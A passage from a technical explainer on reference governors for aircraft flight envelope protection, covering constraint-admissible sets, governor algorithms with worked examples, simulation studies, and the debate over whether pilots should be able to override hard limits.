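The first term is what remains of the initial state, and the other two are the effect of the command. The constraint-admissible set contains every pair of command and state for which the prediction stays within the limits at every step:

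O∞ = { (v, x) : ŷ(k | v, x) ∈ Y for k = 0, 1, 2, … }

Garone and colleagues call this the maximal output admissible set, and *Preview Reference Governors* (2021) shortens the name to maximal admissible set.

The overshoot example can be written as a system with a single state, the angle of attack α:

α(t+1) = −0.2 α(t) + 1.2 v

This is far too crude for a real aircraft, whose state would include at least the pitch rate, but it reproduces the overshoot. From 5°, a command of 15° gives 17°, then 14.6°, then 15.1°, and the angle closes in on 15°. The prediction is

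α(k) = v + (−0.2)ᵏ × (α − v)

At k = 1, the 15° limit requires v ≤ 12.5 + α/6. The largest allowed command is therefore 13.3° when α is 5°, 14.2° when α is 10° and 15° when α is 15°.

### Positive invariance

If a pair of command v and state is in the set, the system can hold v indefinitely without violating a limit, provided the model is right. After the controller applies v for one step, the system's predicted future from its new state is the rest of the future that the first check covered, so v and the new state also form a pair in the set. The same is true at every later step. The set is therefore positively invariant, meaning that a pair that starts in it stays in it for as long as v is held.

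In the example, a command of 13.3° takes the angle of attack from 5° to 15° in one step. If the command stays at 13.3°, the angle falls to 13°, rises to 13.4° and settles at 13.3°. If the command instead rises to 15° as soon as the angle reaches 15°, the angle stays there. Raising the command in two stages gets the aircraft to its limit without overshoot, whereas commanding 15° from the start makes the angle peak at 17°.

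Positive invariance also means that a reference governor can always fall back on its previous command. This guarantee requires a safe start, because an aircraft already at 16° has no admissible command. The set is somewhat conservative because it covers only constant commands. From some states outside it, a time-varying command could still keep the system within its limits.

### Computing the set

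The definition involves infinitely many time steps, and a computer can check only a finite number. In 1991 Gilbert and Tan showed that a finite number is often enough. Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann (2014), in *Computation of the Largest Constraint Admissible Set for Linear Continuous-Time Systems*, restate their algorithm for a system with a fixed target. The version for variable commands works like this:

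1. Start with the limits on y at the present moment, k = 0, and a limit on where the command will eventually take the system.
2. Predict one step further ahead and write down the limits for that step.
3. Find the most extreme values that the limited quantities could take at that step, over all the pairs still in the set. If the limits are linear, each search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.
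4. If any of these values breaks a limit, add the new constraint and go back to step 2. If none does, the constraints for this step are redundant and the set is complete.

Suppose the example also has a lower limit of −5°, and commands must lie between −4.95° and 14.85°, slightly inside the limits. At k = 1, the largest predicted angle is 18.8°, from a state of −5° and a command of 14.85°, so the upper constraint is needed. The lower constraint is also needed. At k = 2, the predictions range only from −4.95° to 14.86°, so the algorithm stops, with six inequalities describing the whole set.

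The computation can stop at the first redundant step because every later step is redundant too. Suppose every pair that satisfies the limits up to step k also satisfies them at step k + 1. After the system moves on by one step, the new pair satisfies the limits for the next k steps, and therefore for one more, which is step k + 2 of the original future. Repeating the argument extends the guarantee to every later step.

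### When the algorithm is sure to stop

As Garone and colleagues state Gilbert and Tan's result, a finite number of steps is enough if A is Schur, the pair (A, C) is observable, Y is compact and commands keep a small steady-state margin. A Schur matrix has all its eigenvalues inside the unit circle, so the effect of the initial state dies away. Observability means that one can work out the whole state from the limited quantities over time, so no part of the state can grow large without affecting them. A compact set is closed and bounded. Observability and compactness together confine the admissible states to a bounded region, and from anywhere in that region a stable system comes close to its steady state within some fixed time.

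The margin is needed because the effect of a constant command, unlike that of the initial state, does not die away. If a command's steady state lies exactly on a limit, even a tiny remaining oscillation can cross it. Each further step may then add a new constraint, and the algorithm may never finish. Engineers therefore require the steady-state value

ȳ = (C (I − A)⁻¹ B + D) v

to lie in (1 − ε)Y, the allowed set scaled down by a small fraction ε. Once the remaining oscillation is sure to be smaller than the gap, all later constraints are redundant. The limits of −4.95° and 14.85° in the example come from ε = 1%, so the margin costs 0.15° at the top. The example is simple enough that the algorithm would have stopped without it, but that is not true in general.

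Gilbert and Tan's theorem does not say how many steps the algorithm will take. For a fixed target, Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann derive an upper bound from a quantity xᵀPx, which behaves like energy and falls at every step until the system comes to rest. They take one ellipsoid of constant energy that encloses all the states within the limits, and a smaller one that fits inside the limits. Any state in the outer ellipsoid reaches the inner one, and stays there, within

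t_max = (ρ_outer² / ρ_inner² − 1) × λ_max(P) / λ_min(Q)

steps, where ρ measures the size of an ellipsoid, Q determines how fast the energy falls, and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Constraints beyond that time cannot matter. The bound can be loose. With the command fixed at 0°, it allows the example up to nine steps, while the algorithm actually stops at its first test.

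Engineers usually compute the set in advance and store the inequalities. For a large system, they may drop constraints that are almost redundant and tighten the rest to compensate. Garone and colleagues report that this can cut computation during operation tenfold, though it reduces performance somewhat. The smaller set may not be positively invariant, but the previous command is still safe to hold because the state and command together remain in the original set.

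The algorithm checks the limits only at the sampled instants, so an aircraft can exceed a limit between them. Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann shrink the computed set by a chosen fraction and sample often enough that the state cannot cross the resulting gap between samples, which makes the guarantee hold in continuous time.

### Gusts and sensor errors

So far the model has been exact. To allow for gusts and other disturbances, engineers add a term to it:

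x(t+1) = A x(t) + B v(t) + B_w w(t)

The disturbance w is unknown but is assumed always to lie in a bounded set W. W is used to calculate how far disturbances could push the limited quantities after k steps, and the limits for that step are tightened by the same amount. If every prediction stays within its tightened limits, the real system stays within the original limits for any disturbances in W.

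Suppose gusts can change the angle of attack in the example by up to 0.5° per step. Their combined effect is at most 0.5° after one step, 0.6° after two and 0.625° in the long run, because each gust's effect shrinks by a factor of five at every step. The upper limit on the prediction falls to 14.5°, then 14.4°, and eventually to 14.375°. From 5°, the largest safe command drops from 13.3° to 12.9°. The set stays positively invariant, and the algorithm still stops after finitely many steps, as long as there is a range of angles between the tightened limits. If gusts could exceed 8° per step, no angle would satisfy both limits, and no command would be admissible.

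Measurement errors shrink the set of safe commands further. If the sensor may be wrong by 1°, a reading of 5° could mean a true angle of 4°, from which the aircraft would overshoot more. The largest safe command is then 12.75°. In general, the guard has to estimate the whole state from a few imperfect measurements. One method keeps a set of possible states. At each step it predicts where those states could have moved and discards any that do not fit the new measurement. This is accurate, but the set can become too complicated to compute easily in real time. A simpler estimator with a fixed error bound lets engineers do most of the computation in advance, but the guard then rules out more commands that would have been safe.

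A reference governor can even work without measurements if the system is stable. The effect of the initial state fades over time, so engineers can predict the current state from past commands and allow for every effect that disturbances might have had. The governor must be more cautious when the possible disturbances are larger.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The guarantee holds only if the true errors stay within the assumed bounds. Suppose the sensor reads 5° when the true angle is 0°, an error five times the assumed maximum. The guard accepts a command of 12.75°, and the angle of attack rises past its limit to 15.3°, or 15.8° with a gust, while every inequality the computer checks remains satisfied.

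An error in the model can have the same effect. In NASA's simulated fighter, the tail lost much of its nose-down power above about 25°, so a linear model that fitted well at lower angles would have been badly wrong there. One remedy is to treat the difference between the linear model and the real system as another bounded disturbance. This preserves the guarantee if the bound is right, but a bound large enough to cover the whole envelope can rule out many safe commands. Another is to measure the current difference and assume it stays constant over the prediction. Garone and colleagues say this has been very useful in some applications, but it no longer guarantees that a safe command will exist at the next step. More recently, *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a governor that works directly from recent measurements.

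The guard can sometimes detect that a bound is wrong. If it keeps a set of possible states and a new measurement fits none of them, then the model, the assumed disturbances or the sensor must be wrong. A measurement that fits is weaker evidence that they are right, because a sensor frozen at a plausible value can match the prediction as long as the aircraft flies steadily.

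## How does a reference governor decide how much of a command to pass?

At every time step, a reference governor receives the command that the pilot or autopilot requests, r(t), and passes a command v(t) to the controller. The simplest version, the scalar reference governor, starts from the command it passed last time and moves as far towards the request as the constraint-admissible set allows:

v(t) = v(t−1) + k (r(t) − v(t−1))

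Here k is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the governor takes the largest value for which the pair (v(t), x(t)) lies in the set. The request passes unchanged when k = 1. If k = 0, the governor repeats its previous command, and further stick movements by the pilot have no effect until the state changes.

Finding k takes very little computing. The stored set is a list of linear inequalities of the form h_x x + h_v v ≤ s. Each inequality that a move towards r would bring closer to its limit gives an upper bound:

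k ≤ (s − h_x x − h_v v(t−1)) / (h_v (r − v(t−1)))

The numerator is the room the previous command leaves under that inequality, and the denominator is the room the full change would use. The governor takes the smallest of these ratios, or 1 if they all exceed 1.

In the angle-of-attack example, the main inequality was v ≤ 12.5 + α/6. Suppose the aircraft is steady at 5° and the pilot requests 14°. The largest admissible command is 13.3°, so k is 8.33/9, or 0.93. One step later the angle has reached 15°, so the inequality allows commands up to 15° and the governor passes the full 14°.

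### Why the previous command is a safe fallback

The governor can always choose k = 0, because the constraint-admissible set is positively invariant. *Prioritization Schemes for Reference and Command Governors*, by Kalabić, Chitalia and colleagues, extends this by induction to a changing command. Each command the governor chooses is in the set, so the governor can safely hold it at the next step.

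For the induction to start, a scalar governor's first command must be known to be admissible, because the governor searches only along the line from its previous command to the request. The easy way to ensure this is to switch the governor on in a steady condition well within the limits, with v set to the command that holds that condition. In the middle of a hard pull-up, there might be no admissible command to start from.

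A scalar governor's fallback is to hold its previous command. It cannot go below that command while the pilot keeps asking for more, even if a gust larger than the assumed bound pushes up the angle of attack.

### A worked example: moving a cart

Garone and colleagues illustrate the scalar governor with a double integrator, a system whose input sets its acceleration. A cart on a frictionless track is one example. With position x₁, speed x₂ and controller output u, the cart obeys

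x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.1 x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + 0.1 u(t)

The controller is the one from the discussion of jumping outputs, u = 0.917 (v − x₁) − 1.682 x₂. Its output must stay within ±0.1, the speed within ±0.1 and the position within ±1.

The cart is at rest at 0, and the request is again r = 0.5. Passing that request on directly would break the output limit at once. Kolmanovsky, Garone and Di Cairano (2014), in *Reference and Command Governors*, simulated almost the same controller without a governor, and the speed also rose to about 0.2, twice its limit.

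The governor's first command is 0.109, the most the output limit allows from rest, so k is 0.218. Hand calculation gives the following values for the later steps.

| Step | Position | Speed | Command passed | k | What limits the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.218 | Output now |
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.127 | 0.047 | Output now |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.147 | 0.052 | Output now |
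| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.167 | 0.058 | Output now |
| 7 | 0.021 | 0.070 | 0.256 | 0.084 | Speed at step 13 |
| 8 to 12 | 0.028 to 0.064 | 0.080 to 0.099 | 0.256 | 0 | Speed at step 13 |
| 13 | 0.074 | 0.100 | 0.257 | 0.002 | Speed at the next step |
| 38 | 0.324 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 1 | Nothing |

For the first few steps, the output stays at its limit of 0.1. As the cart speeds up, the damping term −1.682 x₂ reduces the output, and the governor can raise the command by the same amount.

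At step 7 the speed is only 0.07, but if the governor kept the output at 0.1 and then held the command, the speed would reach 0.1007 six steps later, just over the limit of 0.1. The governor therefore passes slightly less than the output limit would allow. For the next five steps k is 0, because any increase in the command would break the speed limit at step 13. The speed reaches exactly 0.1, and the command then rises by 0.01 per step to keep it there. By step 38 the cart is close enough for the governor to pass the full 0.5, and the controller brings the cart to rest on its own.

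An engineer could also have protected the cart with a low-pass filter, which smooths every command. But the filter would have to be slow enough for the largest request, so it would slow down the small ones too. The governor passes a request of 0.1 at once because that request breaks no limit in this example.

### When the command reaches the request

Suppose the request stays constant, and its steady state lies inside the limits by the small margin ε that made the set computable. Garone and Kolmanovsky (2021), in *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance*, explain why v then reaches r in a finite number of steps. Their proof follows the squared distance between the two. Because the governor could always have kept its previous command, the distance never grows, and each move reduces it by at least the square of the move:

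|v(t−1) − r|² ≥ |v(t) − r|² + |v(t) − v(t−1)|²

The distance between v and r cannot fall below zero, so the moves must shrink towards zero. Once the command barely changes, the state settles close to the steady state for that command. The margin leaves some slack in every limit there, so the governor can move v towards r by at least some fixed amount, or all the way if r is closer than that. The moves cannot both shrink towards zero and stay above a fixed size, so v must reach r. From then on the governor is inactive and the controller responds as designed.

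If the request is outside the limits, v stops at the closest admissible command. In the angle-of-attack example, a pilot who asks for 20° gets 14.85°, which is the 15° limit less the 1% margin.

The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long this takes, and a pilot in a hard manoeuvre rarely holds the stick still. Garone and colleagues cite similar results for requests that vary slowly. The safety guarantee, however, holds for any sequence of requests.

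### From Kapasouris to the command governor

Petros Kapasouris proposed the first reference governors to protect fighter aircraft. They worked in continuous time, and he demonstrated them on linearised fighter models. Many fighters are unstable without constant small corrections from the control surfaces. If a large command drives a surface to its stop, the surface has no travel left for those corrections, and the pilot can lose control of the aircraft.

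In the mid-1990s Elmer Gilbert, Ilya Kolmanovsky and Kok Tin Tan developed governors in discrete time, which suits digital computers better. Their static governor passed v(t) = k r(t), choosing the largest k for which the next state would still be safe if the command then dropped to zero. Because this rule does not use the previous command, v could jump up and down from one step to the next, and researchers abandoned the rule because of this oscillation. It also limited how far the system could move. In the cart example, it could never bring the cart to rest beyond 0.109, because from any greater distance a sudden command to return to zero would require an output beyond −0.1. The dynamic version, the scalar governor described above, removed both problems by measuring each change from the previous command.

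The scalar governor has a weakness of its own when there are several commands. It applies the same k to all of them, so one command that is up against a limit holds back the rest. The vector governor gives each command its own k. The command governor, which Bemporad, Casavola and Mosca proposed in 1997, drops k altogether and searches the whole admissible set for the command closest to the request:

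minimise (v − r)ᵀ Q (v − r), subject to (v, x) being in the set

The matrix Q sets how much a deviation in each command matters. With a single command, the scalar and command governors make the same choice as long as the previous command is admissible. With several commands, the command governor can respond faster, but it has to solve a quadratic program (an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints) at every step.

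A command governor can start without knowing an admissible command, as long as one exists. It can therefore recover after a jolt makes the previous command unsafe, provided some other command is safe. Garone and Kolmanovsky point out that this can be a drawback, because small errors in the model can then cause erratic jumps in the command. A pilot may well find a brief freeze in the command easier to handle than a jump.

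Kalabić and colleagues rank the commands instead of weighting them. Their governor adjusts the less important commands so that it can pass the most important one in full, if possible. They simulated an F-16 commanded to 11° of pitch and a flight path angle of 13.65°, with limits on how far the elevator and flaperons could move. Prioritising pitch makes the aircraft more manoeuvrable, while prioritising flight path helps it follow a trajectory.

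All these governors assume that the command will stay constant. The extended command governor instead plans a command with a constant part and a part that fades over time, which lets it recover from some states where no constant command would be safe. Garone and colleagues report that it also responds faster, especially when the actuators can move only at a limited rate. However, it has to solve a larger optimisation problem.

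### Governors for nonlinear systems

Few aircraft are linear over their whole envelope, and a nonlinear system usually has no short list of inequalities to check. The most direct substitute is to simulate the nonlinear model for each candidate k, holding the resulting command constant and checking the limits along the way. The governor tries k = 1 first, then narrows down the answer by bisection. The main difficulty is determining how long the simulation must run to rule out any later violation.

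A second method avoids prediction by using a Lyapunov function V(x, v), an energy-like measure that never increases while the command v is held constant. Engineers calculate a threshold Γ(v) in advance such that no state with V(x, v) at or below it breaks a limit. The governor then only has to keep V(x, v) ≤ Γ(v). This is quick to check, but it rules out many safe commands because the states below the threshold usually fill only part of the safe region.

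The explicit reference governor does without optimisation as well. It moves the command towards the request at a rate proportional to the remaining margin:

v̇ = c [Γ(v) − V(x, v)] × (r − v) / max(|r − v|, ε)

where c is a positive constant and ε here is a small number that prevents division by zero. As V approaches the threshold, the command slows down, and at the threshold it stops. *Discrete-Time Implementation of Explicit Reference Governor* (2024) applies a sampled version to an aircraft model that stalls at 14.7° angle of attack, with a request for 14°. The target itself is safe, but an overshoot of just 5% would stall the wing.

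Standard theory also assumes that the allowed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed points stays inside it. Airspace with buildings in it is not convex. In *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments*, Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky (2026) divide such a region into convex pieces and build overlapping sets that connect neighbouring pieces. They prove that the governor stays safe and reaches any strictly admissible command in finite time. They tested it only in simulation, with examples that include a quadcopter in a city and a spacecraft manoeuvring near another.

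### How governors relate to model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) also predicts and optimises. At each step, an MPC controller usually plans a whole sequence of control inputs to track the target within the limits, then applies only the first. Garone and colleagues describe a governor as a special case of MPC that makes a single decision, checks its constraints over an effectively unlimited future, and acts on the reference. One form of the extended command governor can be rewritten exactly as an MPC problem.

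Model predictive control normally replaces the existing controller, while a governor is an addition that engineers can switch off without destabilising the aircraft. This matters when a manufacturer has already spent years tuning and certifying the controller.

*Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to adjust the reference rather than the controller's output. In a two-state example, the controller tolerated a gain error of about 8 dB and a phase error of 47° before going unstable. Adding a guard that corrects the controller's output near a limit kept all the trajectories within the limits, but both margins fell to zero while the guard was active. The team therefore moved the guard to the reference, using a condition that restricts how fast the system may approach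 a limit as it gets closer. They describe the result as a form of reference governor, and it kept a simulated missile within its limits during aggressive manoeuvres.

A guard that computes the reference from the state adds another feedback loop, and the controller keeps its stability margins only if that loop is weak enough. The paper's introduction therefore goes too far in saying that the margins are preserved, as its own later analysis shows. The added loop can have a strong effect. While the cart's speed is at the limit, the governor raises the command in step with the position, which cancels the controller's position feedback entirely and in effect turns the position controller into a speed controller.

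### What a governor costs

A governor reduces performance. Without limits, the cart could have taken the full command at once, but the governor took 38 steps to pass it. A governor also gives up some performance that the limits would have allowed, because it assumes constant commands and leaves room for the worst disturbance it was designed for. In *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications*, Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues (2024) recover part of this performance by estimating the disturbance from measurements and cancelling it in the controller, so the governor has to allow only for the error in the estimate. Their examples include an aircraft with ice on its wings and one with an uncertain elevator.

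The scalar governor needs less computation. Garone and colleagues cite one for a fuel cell that ran on a production microcontroller, using 1.3 milliseconds out of every 10 and 4 kB of memory.

The most serious drawback is that the governor depends on its model. If the real system differs from the model, it can reach a state in which even the previous command is inadmissible. The governor usually holds that command anyway and waits. Garone and colleagues warn that it may then "hang up" and stop updating the reference, possibly for a long time. But some mismatch is harmless. They show that an extended command governor designed for a car at 22.5 m/s still prevented a rollover in a simulated manoeuvre at 30 m/s.

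The fallback argument fails if the model changes during operation. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) studies a controller that keeps re-estimating its model from measurements. A command that was safe under the old model may be unsafe under the new one, and the scalar governor cannot correct this because it only chooses commands between the previous one and the request. The paper's governor searches a wider range, which includes commands below the previous one. If no command is safe, it chooses the one with the smallest predicted violation. This governor worked in three simulations, but the paper does not prove that it keeps the system within its limits.

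### Governors on aircraft

Most of the evidence for governors on aircraft comes from simulations, many of which use a single linear model. Garone and colleagues cite a study reporting that a command governor significantly improved reliability and performance on a fighter and a small civil aircraft. The study tested each aircraft at only one point of its envelope, so it did not cover how an aircraft's behaviour changes with speed and altitude. Outside simulation, they cite experiments in which a governor kept a helicopter's rotor controls within their limits.

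Garone and Kolmanovsky used a linear F-16 model to find out how much computing a command governor needs. The model held for Mach 0.6 at 3,000 feet, and they set a deliberately tight angle-of-attack limit of ±4°. The full set had 748 inequalities. They compared three versions:

| Version | Inequalities | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation | 748 | 9.5 ms |
| Optimisation cut off after 3 iterations | 748 | 5.0 ms |
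| Reduced set, one-dimensional search | 106 | 1.9 ms |

All three versions kept within the limits, and the third responded slightly more slowly. To make the shortcuts safe, the governor accepts a new command only if it is admissible and satisfies the inequality from the convergence proof. Otherwise it holds the previous command. The model advanced in 5 ms steps, so the full optimisation was too slow to run in real time on the tablet computer, and the second version barely kept up.

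In the most realistic test, Simon, Härkegård and Löfberg put a command governor into the simulator Saab uses to develop its Gripen fighter (*Command Governor Approach to Maneuver Limiting in Fighter Aircraft*). The simulator models nonlinear aerodynamics, sensors, hydraulics and structural loads, although the team altered some of the data to avoid releasing secrets. The existing controller capped the pilot's command at 9 g and 18° angle of attack, but the aircraft could overshoot both limits.

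They could not use the standard theory. A constraint-admissible set that allowed for every speed and altitude would have been too conservative to be useful, and recomputing the set in flight would have taken too much computation. They also rejected the scalar formula because it cannot reduce the command after a disturbance. Instead, their governor predicted the next 0.67 seconds and chose a command made of a constant part and a fading part. It treated the limits as soft constraints, so the optimisation could accept a violation with a penalty, but the pilot still could not override the governor by pulling harder. With these choices, they gave up the standard theory's guarantee.

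The test manoeuvre was a maximum turn in which the aircraft steadily lost speed, so it reached the load-factor limit first and the angle-of-attack limit later. When the turn started at Mach 0.75 and 1,000 metres, the governor cut the load-factor overshoot from about 0.6 g to 0.1 g and the angle-of-attack overshoot from 1.2° to 0.2°. When it started at Mach 0.4, the overshoot without the governor was larger. The governor reduced it substantially, but its late, abrupt corrections made the angle of attack oscillate slightly.

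Although the governor predicted 0.67 seconds ahead, it reacted only about 0.1 seconds before the overshoot. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the prediction model, which assumed that the aircraft responded as the controller's designers had intended. At a speed and altitude for which the designers had tuned the controller, this was nearly true, and the governor had almost nothing to do. Between those points, the overshoot was larger and the prediction worse. A governor that takes its model from the controller's design targets will therefore tend to be least accurate where it is most needed. Adding a constant correction for the model's error hardly helped, probably because the error lay in the timing and damping of the response.

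### Governors and airliner protections

Airliner protections and reference governors both leave the inner controller in place and act on the command. They differ mainly in how they find the limit. Airbus sets alpha prot and alpha max in advance from flight tests, as a function of configuration and Mach number. A governor recalculates the largest safe command at every step by predicting forward from the current state.

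Current protections commonly clip the command at a fixed value. Autenrieb and colleagues object that clipping alone ignores how the aircraft responds on the way to that value.

*Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) describes a classical scheme that gradually reduces the pilot's command as the aircraft nears its limit. The scheme also converts the load-factor limit into an angle of attack, so one mechanism can enforce both limits. For an airliner that can just support its weight at 120 knots, 2.5 g at 250 knots corresponds to a little under 60% of alpha max, if lift is proportional to angle of attack. The Airbus pitch protection likewise begins to slow the rotation 5° before its limit. These rules partly make up for the lack of a prediction, but engineers tune them by hand and rely on testing to show that the overshoot is acceptable.

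Airliner protections can also add inputs that the pilot did not give. High-speed protection adds a nose-up command, and alpha floor adds thrust. A scalar governor can only choose a point between its last command and the pilot's request, so another system has to provide any safe response outside that range.

The governor's advantage is a proof that covers every state and command in its set, including combinations that no test crew has flown. But the proof applies only to the model, and the Gripen study had to give it up to handle a realistic aircraft. Fixed thresholds have no such proof, but test crews can pull the stick fully back and measure how far the real aircraft overshoots.

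## Should pilots be able to override the limits?

Engineers have to decide what happens when a pilot tries to exceed a limit. An Airbus in normal law prevents it however hard the pilot pulls, while a Boeing 777 allows it if the pilot pulls hard enough. Manufacturers and pilots have argued over this choice since the A320 entered service. The choice need not be the same for every limit, because exceeding the critical angle of attack loses lift, while exceeding 2.5 g can bring an aircraft out of a dive sooner.

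### The case for hard limits

Airbus argues that a hard limit lets the pilot act without hesitating. Waldrop reported the argument in *Science* in 1989, with the example of a pilot who must swerve to avoid another aircraft. In a conventional airliner, the pilot would probably hold back for fear of losing control, but in an A320 the pilot can immediately move the stick as far as it will go.

John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, made a similar case in *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999). An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career, and Lauber saw no reason to let such a pilot fly in an unfamiliar regime. If there is ground ahead, the pilot can pull the stick fully back, and the Airbus will go to its best permitted angle of attack, retract the speed brakes and add take-off thrust. According to Evans, about 100 feet is the difference between surviving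 and dying in most accidents of this kind. Lauber compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which also take control from the pilot and stop the aircraft better than the pilot could. Ron Rogers of the Air Line Pilots Association replied that pilots can switch the anti-skid off.

Rogers's own paper contains some of the best evidence for hard limits. In 1995 an American Airlines jet with conventional controls hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, while the crew were trying to climb over it. Rogers quotes the accident report's estimate that the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact if the pilots had held it exactly at the angle of attack where the stall warning begins. An angle-of-attack limiter does this automatically, which is hard to do by hand because the speed and the force on the control column keep changing.

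### The case for soft limits

Rogers argues that a designer who blocks pilot error may replace it with designer error. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and skimmed over the water. Its computers allowed reverse thrust only when there was enough weight on both main wheels. By the time the wheels had settled, too little runway remained for the aircraft to stop. The accident report recommended studying an emergency way for pilots to use the spoilers and thrust reversers regardless of the computer logic.

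In another of his examples, Airbus had assumed that no A300 would roll faster than 40° per second, so a higher rate triggered a reset of the display system. One aircraft exceeded that rate during an upset, and its pilots temporarily lost all their displays.

A real F-16 also entered the kind of deep stall that NASA found in its fighter simulations, where the limiter blocked the recovery. In Flight Test Safety's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022), a talk by Terry Lutz, who worked on the F-16 test programme and later for Airbus, he describes a test flight in which the pilot had to use a recovery parachute to get out of the stall. Engineers then added a switch that gives the pilot direct command of the tail, and pilots can now practise the recovery with an instructor.

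Rogers also cites the US rule that makes the captain the final authority over the aircraft's operation. This argument is weaker because the rule does not require manufacturers to make any particular manoeuvre possible.

### What more than 2.5 g would gain

The case for an override is better for load factor than for angle of attack, because the airframe has strength in reserve. Rogers calculates this reserve for an A320. At a take-off weight of 169,750 pounds, 2.5 g corresponds to a lift of 424,375 pounds, and the 50% safety factor raises that to 636,562 pounds. If the aircraft weighs 130,000 pounds on descent, the higher figure corresponds to 4.9 g.

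Rogers concedes that engineering analysis supports only about 3.8 g. One reason is that an engine mount has to carry the engine's weight times the load factor, however little fuel is left. The 4.9 g figure is also an ultimate load, at which the structure may be about to break. By the same scaling, the limit load is only 3.3 g.

The benefit of a harder pull depends mainly on how steep the dive is. If the pilot reaches load factor n at once and the speed V stays constant, the height lost in levelling out from a dive at angle γ is

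Δh = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

At 300 knots this gives:

| Dive angle | Height lost at 2.5 g | Height lost at 3.5 g |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | 7 feet | 4 feet |
| 30° | 680 feet | 420 feet |
| 60° | 2,300 feet | 1,450 feet |

In an ordinary descent, the extra 1 g saves almost no height before the aircraft levels out. It helps more when the ground ahead is rising and the aircraft must climb steeply as soon as possible. On the same assumptions, a pilot who pulls from level flight into a 20° climb at 3.5 g will be about 120 feet higher than one who pulls at 2.5 g by the time the 2.5 g pilot reaches 20°. By Evans's estimate, that difference could decide whether the aircraft survives.

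Using this reserve is risky. At 3.5 g the aircraft is within 7% of the ultimate load that regulators require it to withstand. Airliners usually have no g meter, and on the 777 the only sign that the pilot has passed 2.5 g is that the control column becomes harder to pull.

### Escape manoeuvres in flight

Rogers, Lutz and two other pilots from the association's evaluation committee compared the two designs. They practised in the manufacturers' engineering simulators, then all four flew a 777-300 and three flew an A330-200. In each run they descended at 1,500 feet per minute and pulled up as if a terrain warning had sounded. In some runs they pulled up gently, aiming for a pitch rate of 3° per second, a technique many airlines taught for every aircraft type. In others they pulled up hard, holding the stick fully back in the Airbus and pulling aggressively in the Boeing.

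| Aircraft and configuration | Pull | Pitch rate | Load factor | Height lost | Time below starting height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing flaps, 145 knots | Gentle | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 75–82 feet | 7.8 s |
| A330, landing flaps, 145 knots | Hard | 6.0°/s | 1.44 g | 35–52 feet | 5.3 s |
| A330, clean, 250 knots | Gentle | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 68 feet | 5.7 s |
| A330, clean, 250 knots | Hard | 5.5°/s | 1.83 g | 40 feet | 3.4 s |
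| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | Gentle | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 50 feet | 5.7 s |
| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | Hard | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 67 feet | 4.8 s |
| 777, clean, 300 knots | Gentle | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 80 feet | 4.7 s |
| 777, clean, 300 knots | Hard | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 60 feet | 3.1 s |

The ranges reflect disagreements between Rogers's text and his data table. In the A330, the hard pull was better in both configurations. When the aircraft flown with the gentle pull had regained its starting height, the one flown with the hard pull was 115 feet higher with landing flaps and 172 feet higher in the clean configuration. In the 777 with landing flaps, the aircraft lost more height at first with the hard pull than with the gentle one, although the simulator had predicted an improvement. In that run, the pilot raised the nose to 30° and set off the stall warning. After gaining 900 feet, the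 aircraft stopped climbing at 105 knots with full thrust.

None of the runs reached the 2.5 g load-factor limit, so overriding it would have changed nothing in these tests. Even with the stick fully back at 250 knots, the A330 reached only 1.83 g, possibly because its pitch limit acted first. The tests compared how easily pilots could use the performance inside the envelope. Rogers found no distinct advantage for either design in raw performance, but the pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the A330.

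The comparison is rough because the aircraft flew at different weights and speeds and the team made few runs. All the pilots who flew the A330 were experienced on the similar A320, while none was qualified on the 777. The pilots still preferred soft limits, a preference Rogers calls a "subjective judgement" based on emergencies that designers might not foresee.

Before these tests, no US airline flying Airbus aircraft followed the manufacturer's advice to pull the stick fully back. Lutz recalls that the airlines wanted one procedure for both conventional and fly-by-wire aircraft. United Airlines changed its procedure after the tests. Until then, its Airbus pilots had not been using the main advantage of hard limits.

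Rogers's paper has better evidence for letting pilots override limits on engine thrust. In United's 777 simulator, crews took off into wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, with engines of 74,000 or 90,000 pounds of thrust. In one wind pattern, the average height loss fell from 380 feet to 200 feet with the stronger engines. In another, the aircraft lost no height with either engine. Some airliners' engines can produce more thrust than the computers allow, and the MD-90 lets the pilot reach the extra thrust in an emergency by pushing the throttles through a bar. Extra thrust can pitch the nose up or make the aircraft hard to control after an engine failure, but it does not require the pilot to overload the wing.

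### Did China Airlines 006 need 5 g?

Supporters of soft limits often cite China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747SP was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how the autopilot held altitude while the speed fell. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it turned the control wheel left to counter the uneven thrust, until it had turned the wheel as far as its authority allowed.

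The aircraft began to roll right. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the bank had reached 64°. The aircraft rolled all the way over and dived, with its nose as much as 68° below the horizon. The captain stabilised it at about 9,500 feet. The dive and the pull-outs tore off large parts of the tail, but only two of the 274 people aboard suffered serious injuries.

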